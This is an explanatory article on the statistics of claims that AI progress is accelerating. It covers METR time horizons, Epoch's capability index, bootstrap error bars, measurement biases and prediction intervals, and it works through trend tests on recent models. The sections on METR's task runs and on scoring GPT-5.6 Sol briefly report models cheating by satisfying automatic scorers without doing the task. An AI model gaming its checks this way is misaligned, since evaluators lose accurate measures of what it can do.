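# Is a new AI model above the trend line? Statistical standards for claims of acceleration

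## Trend lines in AI progress and what "above trend" can mean

AI companies release new models every few months, and research organisations score them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The best models' scores have risen steadily enough that analysts can plot them against release dates, draw a curve through them, and extend it to later dates. This curve is called the trend line. When a new model scores above the line for its release date, commentators call it "above trend", and many also say that AI progress is accelerating.

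On 20 February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, as Blockchain News relayed. A time horizon is roughly the length of task that a model completes half the time. Five days later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a mood that had gone "from feverish to panicked". Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that at a 50% success rate the model was "slightly above the trend line" but "well within confidence intervals". At an 80% success rate, it looked to him exactly on trend or slightly below.

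A reader can conclude little from such a point about whether the model was above trend. The trend line ran through the error bar, so the old trend could have produced this score. But the bar stretched from 6 to 98 hours, which is four doublings, or about a year of progress at the pace METR had estimated for models since 2024 (one doubling every 89 days). The measurement therefore could not distinguish a model on the old trend from one eight months ahead of it. A score "within confidence intervals" of the line is weak evidence that the trend held, because it shows only that the data do not rule the trend out.

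### The two yardsticks

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. When there is no reliable human time, METR often uses an expert's estimate. AI models then attempt each task several times. They usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, and METR fits a smooth curve to the fall in each model's success rate as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how hard the task is, not how long the model works alone. On tasks it can do, a model is typically several times faster than a person.

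The curve has two adjustable numbers. If t is the length of a task, the probability of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6 the two were far apart. After a correction to its method, METR (2026) gave the model 11 hours 59 minutes at 50%, while Todd put the 80% horizon at about one hour.

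Todd's two readings, one a little above trend and one not, are not separate tests of the model, because both come from the same task runs and the same curve. METR reports that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. That alone can put a model above one trend line and below the other.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. Any single benchmark soon stops distinguishing between models, because weak ones all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting about 40 benchmarks on one scale. Its statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. The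 slope is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, for example, a model at ECI 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

Those numbers have no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning scores to two models, 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch intends ten points to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, as with IQ, the intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions, so equal gaps in points, including distances above trend,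 need not represent equal gains in ability.

Both measures changed in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, and the new version adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Epoch moved the ECI to a new statistical method, which shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The spring dispute over Opus 4.6 is based on METR's earlier suite.

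### Straight lines, residuals and error bars

The time horizons that METR (2026) published in January range from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. On a linear axis tall enough for Opus 4.5, GPT-4 sits at about one percent of the height, and differences between the early models are hard to see. METR therefore uses a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 4 to 8 minutes is as tall as the step from 4 to 8 hours.

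On such an axis, steady doubling makes a straight line. If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is h₀ × 2^(t/d). Its base-2 logarithm is log₂(h₀) + t/d, which rises by the same amount every month. The slope of a trend line is this amount of rise per unit of time, here 1/d doublings a month. A faster rate of progress means a steeper line. (A line that curves upward on a logarithmic axis is growing faster than exponentially, or "superexponentially".)

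ECI scores don't need this conversion, because the scale already behaves like a logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models of September 2024. Five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the time horizon has doubled about every four months.

A residual is the vertical distance between a model's score and the trend line. Dividing the residual by the line's monthly slope gives the number of months the model is ahead, which is how much later the old trend would have reached the same score.

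The score is uncertain because a different but equally reasonable set of tasks would have given a different result. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval usually extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. The 95% means that if METR repeatedly drew new tasks and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. On a chart, the interval appears as the model's error bar.

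Suppose the trend line doubles every four months and is at 8 hours on the day a new model comes out. The model scores 12 hours, with an error bar from 6 to 24 hours.

- In base-2 logarithms the line is at 3 and the score at 3.58, so the residual is 0.58 of a doubling.
- The slope is a quarter of a doubling per month, which puts the model 2.3 months ahead.
- The error bar extends one full doubling each way, so the standard error is 1/1.96, or 0.51 of a doubling.

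A headline could truthfully say that this model beat the trend by 50%. Yet the residual is barely larger than one standard error, and the line at 8 hours lies comfortably inside the bar. (Whether the bar touches the line is only a first check. The line is an estimate too, and individual models scatter around it, so a proper comparison needs a prediction interval, the range in which one new model should fall if the old trend continues.)

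The error bar in this example is realistic. A piece for METR on the 2025 paper's limitations, written by one of its main authors, says that error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, and the author said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks. Even so, the author sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The paper aimed to estimate the slope of the long-run trend, and the exact horizon of any one model mattered much less.

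### Three claims in one phrase

People who call a model "above trend" may be claiming any of three things. The weakest claim is that the model's measured score is above the line. A stronger claim is that capability has jumped once, after which progress continues at the old rate. The strongest is that the rate of progress has risen and will stay higher. Only this last claim describes acceleration in the strict sense, which is the sense Ho and colleagues use when they look for a change in the slope of capability scores over time.

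Suppose three record models, each better than everything before it, come out four months apart with horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. The trend line gives 8 hours for the next release date. The fourth model scores 16. Here are three ways the story could continue, all in hours:

| | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 (release day) | Month 16 | Month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend line | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
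| Lucky score | 1 | 2 | 4 | **16** | 16 | 32 |
| One-time jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | **16** | 32 | 64 |
| Faster rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | **16** | 64 | 256 |

In the "lucky score" row, the fourth model scored above the line because the tasks happened to suit it. Its true horizon was 8 hours, and the next release is back on the line. After a one-time jump, every later model stays one doubling above the line. With a faster rate, the gap widens from one doubling to two and then three, because horizons now double every two months instead of every four.

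The three rows are identical up to release day, so no statistical method can use those four scores to tell them apart. Anyone who claims that day that progress has accelerated is relying on something other than the chart.

Evidence beyond the benchmark scores may be good, and Todd looked for it when he considered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released two months after Opus 4.6. The result could have been a fluke, or a one-time jump from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. It could also have been the start of lasting faster progress, either because models were learning general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks or because AI tools had made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd thought the fluke and the burst of compute were the most plausible explanations but could not rule out any of the four. He drew on prices,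 staff surveys and estimates of research productivity because the benchmark scores alone could not settle the question.

The same situation arose on the ECI in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues noted that this was above what the earlier trend would have predicted, but that it was "just one data point". A broader claim came the same month. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that capabilities jumped once and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same, but he thinks the scores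 of unreleased models refute that argument.

The difference between a one-time jump and a faster rate matters most for forecasts. In the invented series, the old trend line reaches a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, around month 30. A one-time jump moves that date to month 26, and the faster rate moves it to month 19. The old line reaches 2,000 hours, a working year, around month 44. The jump still brings that date forward by only four months, to month 40, while the faster rate brings it forward by a year and a half, to month 26. A jump brings every future date forward by the same amount, but a faster rate shortens the whole remaining wait, so its effect grows with the distance to the milestone.

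Todd estimated that if existing trends merely continued, they would probably lead to something like AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, in three to four years, and that an acceleration could do it in one to two. An intermediate possibility is that growth speeds up only temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January figures, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. In the long run, a temporary speed-up like this has the same effect as a one-time jump spread over a couple of years, in that later milestones all arrive earlier by a fixed amount.

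## What a model's error bar contains and leaves out

METR estimates a model's time horizon from its passes and failures on a suite of tasks. The suite used in the first half of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. The tasks take a person from about a second to at most 30 hours. METR runs a model on every task six times (eight was typical in March), inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps. Reviewers then look for runs that exhausted their budget and runs in which the model cheated by satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the task. METR then fits a curve to the model's success rates on each task.

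### From task runs to an interval

The assumption behind the curve is easiest to see in logarithms. With p for the probability of success and the other symbols as before, the formula becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls linearly with steepness β as the logarithm of task length rises. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

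For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's time horizons after its March correction were about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by about two-thirds. This curve is shallow, with a predicted success rate of 37% on 30-hour tasks and 20% on tasks of about 120 hours. METR had no tasks beyond 30 hours, so it never observed the lower part of the curve.

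To find out how far h depends on the particular tasks in the suite, METR uses a bootstrap, a method that imitates new samples by redrawing from the old one:

1. Draw families at random from the 80, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are 80 again. Some families come up two or three times, and on average 37% don't come up at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way, and within each task, draw attempts.
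3. Recompute the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.
4. Repeat this many times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded horizons is the error bar.

The redrawing happens in layers because results within a layer resemble each other. For example, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured this across 26 models. If attempts were independent given a task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, so the bar would narrow with more tasks but hardly at all with more runs per task.

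*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the procedure gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The bar is lopsided even on a logarithmic axis, extending about 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

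### What the bootstrap holds fixed

Every redrawn sample uses the same formula for the curve and the same human time for each task. The error bar therefore covers chance differences in which tasks METR had, but not any mistake in the formula or the human times.

The errors that an error bar leaves out can be large. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models. They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are roughly equally hard for AI models, which a straight line can't represent. The new curve predicted results on held-out task families better on all 12 of their scoring measures. It also substantially changed several older models' horizons of between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases moving them outside METR's published 95% intervals. Those intervals are therefore too narrow to cover every source of error, including the choice of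 curve.

In March 2026 METR examined how much such choices mattered for recent models. It concentrated on Opus 4.6, whose estimate was closest to the end of the suite and so depended most on the assumptions. The last column below converts each reduction into months of progress, using METR's figure of one doubling every 89 days.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change | Months of progress removed |
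|---|---|---|---|
| As published after the March correction | 11 h 59 min | | |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | −25% | 1.2 |
| One steepness β for all models | a little over 8 h | −30% | 1.5 |
| Corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1.9 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% | 2.2 |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | −55% | 3.4 |

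The private-task figure differs in kind from the others because it leaves out the public tasks, which a developer could in principle have trained a model on. These make up about 15% of the suite and include all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of optimisation problem and that a few such tasks can move a horizon a long way. If so, 7 hours 11 minutes is no more correct than 11 hours 59 minutes, because it is the result a slightly different suite would have given, and the bootstrap already covers that kind of variation.

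The bootstrap doesn't cover the other rows, which change the formula or the human times. METR points out that reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside the published interval, which is true and somewhat reassuring. But an interval can contain a corrected value and still be in the wrong place. If the correction for noisy task lengths is right and scales the whole interval equally, the interval moves from 5.3–66 hours to about 3.4–42 hours. Any comparison with a trend line should then use the lower interval.

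### Why most corrections lower the newest horizons

Random error would push some estimates up and others down. Most of METR's alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, which suggests that part of the error is bias.

One cause is the occasional failure on a very easy task, which the formula treats as nearly impossible for a strong model. In the fitting procedure, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% costs ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. The cheapest way to lower the cost is to make the whole curve shallower, so that failures on short tasks look less surprising. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and there are no tasks beyond 30 hours to pull it back down. The second row of the table shows the effect. METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes, which is a better performance than its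 real one, and its horizon fell by a quarter. (Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.)

The mistake that METR corrected in March also inflated the horizons of recent models. METR's fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The reduction for Opus 4.6 was equivalent to about three weeks of progress at the 89-day pace.

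Giving every model the same steepness removes much of this sensitivity, because a few odd failures can no longer flatten one model's curve. When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the results on it, the shared-steepness version also did best on both of METR's measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beats METR's standard curve on nearly all of their own measures. These results are a fairly strong reason to prefer a figure of a little over 8 hours to the published 12.

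The human times introduce a different bias. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no valid human times and rely on an expert's estimate. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error in measured times, but nothing reduces the error in the expert estimates. Cotra notes that long tasks rely on guesses more often.

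Noise of this size makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, because the highest of 200 noisy measurements are likely to be high partly because of positive errors. A task listed at 20 hours may really take 10, and a model that solves it gets credit for 20. METR tried to correct for this with a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). It added extra noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve on 200 such datasets at each noise level, and recorded how the horizon grew with the noise. It then extrapolated back to zero noise, which gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6.

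That number is less certain than its precision suggests. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 95% range of results ran from no change to an increase of 150%. Overall, METR guesses that noise inflates frontier horizons enough to justify reducing them by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, in which METR capped task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

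Other choices lower the horizon estimates. METR ignores people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting them would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, since a failed six-hour attempt is some evidence that a task takes longer than six hours. The same analysis found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the error bars by only 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

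An error like that matters less for claims about trends than its size suggests. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the trend line is also 2.3 times too high, and the residual stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that affects only the newest models is much worse, because it raises the latest points without moving the line.

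Most of the biases that METR found are of this worse kind. Correcting for noise did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, and crediting models with all the short tasks substantially lowered only Opus 4.6's horizon. Todd had judged the uncorrected February figure only slightly above the trend line, so a correction of one or two months could remove the excess.

This doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 was on trend, since the corrections are uncertain. METR researcher Tom Cunningham raised a related problem. Most of the longer tasks lack human completion times, so consistently misjudging their length could distort, in either direction, estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. METR's harder tasks may also have gone to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

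### At the end of the task suite

To bound a model's time horizon from above and below, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails and tasks that it usually solves. As models improve, the tasks they usually fail run out, so the upper end of the error bar becomes unreliable before the lower end does.

Opus 4.5 already had this problem in late 2025. On METR's older suite, its estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end was more than four times the estimate. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite and raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

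In May, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long.

The Mythos interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, although METR had less material for measuring the stronger model. A bootstrap only resamples tasks already in the suite. It shows how the estimate would vary if those five long tasks came up more or less often, but not how Mythos would do on 40-hour tasks, because the suite had none. Any figure above 30 hours comes from extending the curve. The interval's upper end of 55 hours is therefore not a limit on what Mythos could do, and comparing the model with a trend line gives, at best, a lower limit for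 its residual.

A bootstrapped error bar assumes one rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated, so it leaves out uncertainty about which rule to use. In June, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three different horizons, depending on how it scored those runs, and did not regard the figures as robust. An evaluator could count such a run as a failure, since the model didn't do the task, or leave it out, since it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. The choice can matter a great deal when there is little data on long tasks. Six runs on each of five tasks make 30 runs beyond 16 hours, and reversing the results of all six runs on one task changes the raw success rate for that group by 20 percentage points.

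METR has since changed its approach. When it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and tested capability with five tasks. These included a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a dataset of conceptual arguments.

The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues should help to put an upper limit on strong models' horizons again, but they also bring back the problem of uncertain human times, since Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that difficulty may not rise with length in the same way beyond the old range. The update also includes open-ended work that calls for judgement. In one exercise, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Horizons from suites with different mixes of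 work aren't directly comparable, so METR must score the earlier models again to produce a trend that spans the change, as it did for 14 models in January.

### Error bars on the capability indices

The statistical model behind the ECI comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The ECI treats AI models as the test-takers and whole benchmarks as the questions.

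The index doesn't use human times, so it avoids errors in them, but it depends heavily on which benchmarks a model has scores for. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and required scores on only four benchmarks per model. They acknowledge that one number can't describe a model fully. Several Claude models did better than their capability score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A new Claude model with mostly coding results would therefore get too high a score on the index.

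The error bars in their paper don't measure this. Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability away from its best value until the fit to the data became 5% worse, and drew the bar that far. The method shows how tightly the existing scores pin down the model. But the 5% is a convention with no probability attached, so nobody should read such a bar as a 95% confidence interval or divide it by 1.96 to get a standard error. The bars on benchmark difficulty are widest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which few models have done well, and strong new models depend on exactly these benchmarks because they have nearly solved the older ones. (Since Epoch changed its method in November, bars on its current chart need not follow the paper's recipe.)

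Anthropic uses its own version of the index, the AECI, to judge whether its models are improving faster. It builds the AECI largely from internal benchmarks, and the scores aren't comparable with the public ones. To get error bars, Anthropic fits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and measures how much the results vary.

This does address the choice of benchmarks, but it understates the uncertainty. Any two of the subsets have most of their benchmarks in common, so the results resemble each other more than results from fresh sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the size of the understatement is easy to work out. Suppose a model's index were the average of its scores on n benchmarks, and those scores varied with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the average is s/√n. If someone instead draws random subsets that contain a share f of the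 benchmarks, the subset averages scatter around the full average with a standard deviation of

(s/√n) × √(1/f − 1)

With f = 0.8, the last factor is √(1.25 − 1) = 0.5, so the spread across subsets is half the true standard error. For instance, with 25 benchmarks and a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard error is 2 points, but the averages of random sets of 20 would have a standard deviation of only 1 point. Doubling the error bar would correct this, as would drawing half of the benchmarks each time, which makes the factor exactly 1. METR's bootstrap avoids the problem because it draws as many families as it started with and puts each one back after drawing it.

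The formula s/√n gives the error of a simple average, so it applies only approximately to the AECI, which comes from a fitted curve that gives some benchmarks more weight than others. A benchmark that a model has completely solved also adds little information about that model. If several benchmarks test much the same skill, the true error is larger than s/√n, which is the same reason METR redraws whole families of tasks. Doubling an AECI error bar is therefore a sensible first correction, but the result may still be too small.

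### Two models scored on the same tasks

When METR's suite happens to contain long tasks that suit AI models, every strong model gets a horizon that is too high. That error appears in each model's bar, but it largely cancels when one model is compared with another. If the two standard errors are a and b, and r is the correlation between the errors, then the standard error of the difference is

√(a² + b² − 2rab)

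If two models' error bars each extend a factor of two in both directions, each model has a standard error of 0.51 doublings. The standard error of the difference between them is 0.72 doublings if their errors are uncorrelated, 0.51 if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.32 if it is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, a model with a horizon 60% longer than the other's would be just distinguishable from it, even though their error bars would overlap for about two-thirds of their length.

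METR's published intervals don't show how large the correlation is, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. An outsider can estimate it from METR's published raw data and code by repeatedly drawing one set of tasks, fitting both models to it and recording the ratio of their horizons. The METR researcher who wrote about the time horizon's limitations described the error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller", which fits a moderate correlation better than a high one.

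The same cancellation helps when a new model is compared with a trend line, since METR scored the models behind the line on the same tasks. It fails when a model is unusually good at a few tasks. On four of the five RE-Bench problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Removing the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. On the full suite, Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. If GPT-5.2's horizon also changed by only 5 to 10%, Opus 4.6's horizon on the private tasks alone is about a tenth to a third longer than GPT-5.2's.

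## Testing a new score against an extrapolated line

To decide whether a new score is surprising, an analyst needs to know how far from the trend line a new model would typically land if the trend had not changed. Most scores would fall above or below even a perfectly placed line, because some models come from unusually large training runs and others happen to suit the benchmarks.

### The prediction interval and the confidence band

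Analysts usually fit a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Suppose they fit one to n earlier scores and extend it to the release date t₀ of a new model. The typical distance between the extended line and the new score, called the standard error of prediction, is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Sxx)

Here s measures how widely the earlier models scatter around the line. It is the square root of their summed squared residuals divided by n − 2. (The divisor is n − 2 because a line has two adjustable numbers, which the fit has already used to get close to the points.) The mean release date of the earlier models is t̄, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that date. Each term under the root stands for a different reason why a new score might miss the line:

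- The 1 stands for the new model's own scatter. It will miss the line by about s, as the earlier models did.
- The 1/n stands for uncertainty about the height of the line, which shrinks as models accumulate.
- The last term stands for uncertainty about the slope. A small error in the slope does little harm near the middle of the data but grows with distance, so the term rises as t₀ moves away from t̄. It is smaller when the earlier models span a longer period.

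The 95% prediction interval extends 2.26 of these standard errors above and below the line when there are 11 earlier models, and 2.09 when there are 21. These multipliers come from Student's t distribution and are larger than the normal distribution's 1.96 because s is itself an estimate.

Without the leading 1, the formula gives the standard error of the line itself, and the same multiplier gives the confidence band. Penn State's course page *Prediction Interval for a New Response* compares the two formulas and points out that enough data can make the confidence band arbitrarily narrow, at least near the middle of the data, but not the prediction interval. More data doesn't reduce the scatter of individual models around the line.

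Many charts show only a band for the uncertainty in the fitted line. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis of public benchmark results, shades such bands around its trend lines and explains in a note that they do not include every source of uncertainty. A reader who misses the note could easily conclude that a point outside the shading breaks the trend.

Even experts can confuse the uncertainty of an estimate with the variation in individual outcomes. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three experiments in which medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty saw the same findings in different forms. People who saw only the uncertainty of the estimate tended to overestimate the effects. Those who also saw how widely individual outcomes varied judged the effects more accurately. On a chart of AI progress, the equivalent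 would be to draw the prediction interval as well as the confidence band around the trend line.

Penn State lists four conditions for the formula: a straight-line relationship, independent errors, errors that follow a bell curve, and equal scatter throughout. It adds that the prediction interval depends strongly on the bell curve. The date must also fall within the range of the data, which is never true of a new release. *Prediction and Robustness*, another set of course notes, advises against extrapolation whenever possible, since there is no evidence that the line continues. This objection is serious for a forecast but matters less for a test, because the test works out what scores would look like *if* the line continued. But a score outside the interval then counts against all the analyst's assumptions, including the straight line and the even scatter, not only against a constant rate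 of progress.

### GPT-5.5 Pro against eleven earlier records

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, set a new record on the ECI. Epoch AI's table of record scores since the first reasoning models has 11 earlier entries, from September 2024 to March 2026. The last two columns of the table below come from a least-squares line fitted to those 11 entries.

| Record model | Release date | ECI | Trend line | Residual |
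|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 137.74 | −1.10 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 141.27 | +1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 145.10 | −0.47 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.69 | +1.37 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 147.71 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 149.85 | +0.15 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 152.09 | −1.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 153.64 | −0.58 |
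| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 154.49 | +0.58 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 156.55 | −0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 157.58 | +0.97 |
| **GPT-5.5 Pro (not in the fit)** | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 159.38 | **+2.33** |

The line rises by 13.4 points a year, or 1.12 a month, so GPT-5.5 Pro was about two months ahead. (Using only record models biases the line somewhat, which is a separate matter.) The test takes four steps:

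1. The squared residuals of the 11 earlier models add up to 10.3. Dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives s = 1.07 points.
2. The new model came out 275 days after the mean date of the others. The slope term is 0.253 and 1/n is 0.091, which together make 0.344.
3. The standard error of the line is 1.07 × √0.344 = 0.63 points. The standard error of prediction is 1.07 × √1.344 = 1.24 points.
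4. Multiplying each by 2.26 gives a confidence band from 158.0 to 160.8 and a prediction interval from 156.6 to 162.2.

The score of 161.7 is outside the band but inside the interval. The residual is 1.88 standard errors of prediction, for a two-sided p-value of 0.09. If the old trend had continued and the conditions held, about one new model in eleven would have scored at least this far from the line, above or below it.

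The prediction interval is the right one to use for a single new score, and here it doesn't support calling the model either "on trend" or "above trend" with any confidence. Someone looking at a chart of the result could still reach either conclusion. Epoch's 90% error bar for the model runs from 159.0 to 164.9 and covers the line, which might be read as "on trend". But the score lies clearly outside the confidence band, so someone using that band would call the model "above trend".

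The p-value of 0.09 also depends on the choice of a two-sided test. Someone who had decided in advance to look only for scores above the line could use a one-sided test, which halves the p-value to 0.047, below the customary threshold of 0.05. Someone who chose the one-sided test after seeing that the score was high would be cheating, though they might not realize it.

Epoch AI also revises its scores. In its July 2026 edition, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 points and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. The same test on these scores gives a slope of about 13.1 points a year and a prediction of about 159.1 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The band runs from about 157.9 to 160.4, and the prediction interval from 156.6 to 161.7. The residual is about 2.2 points and p is about 0.08, so the conclusion is the same.

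Mixing editions would be much worse. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in an early edition from Epoch AI and 153.8 in the July edition. That 1.8-point difference is three-quarters of the residual under test, so an analyst who compared a score from a new edition with a line from an old one could create or erase most of a two-month lead.

### Keeping the new model out of the fit

Least squares pulls the line towards every point in the fit, most strongly towards those at the ends, where the newest model always is. If GPT-5.5 Pro were the twelfth point in the fit, the line would rise towards it, and its residual would shrink from 2.33 to 1.73 points. Its distance from the line would also count as ordinary scatter, which would increase s from 1.07 to 1.20. Both effects would make the new model look less unusual than it was.

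Other models from the period of suspected acceleration should be left out of the fit for the same reason. If progress sped up in the spring of 2026, every release that spring could have benefited, and a line fitted to some of them would already include part of the change. *How good is Mythos?* leaves GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 out of its trend lines, as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The analyst should fix the cut-off date before looking at the residuals, because afterwards it is tempting to drop whichever high scores would have raised the line.

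### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

Checking whether error bars overlap is far too strict a test for a difference between two models. Many readers use this test and conclude from any overlap that the models are equally good, or at least that the difference isn't statistically significant.

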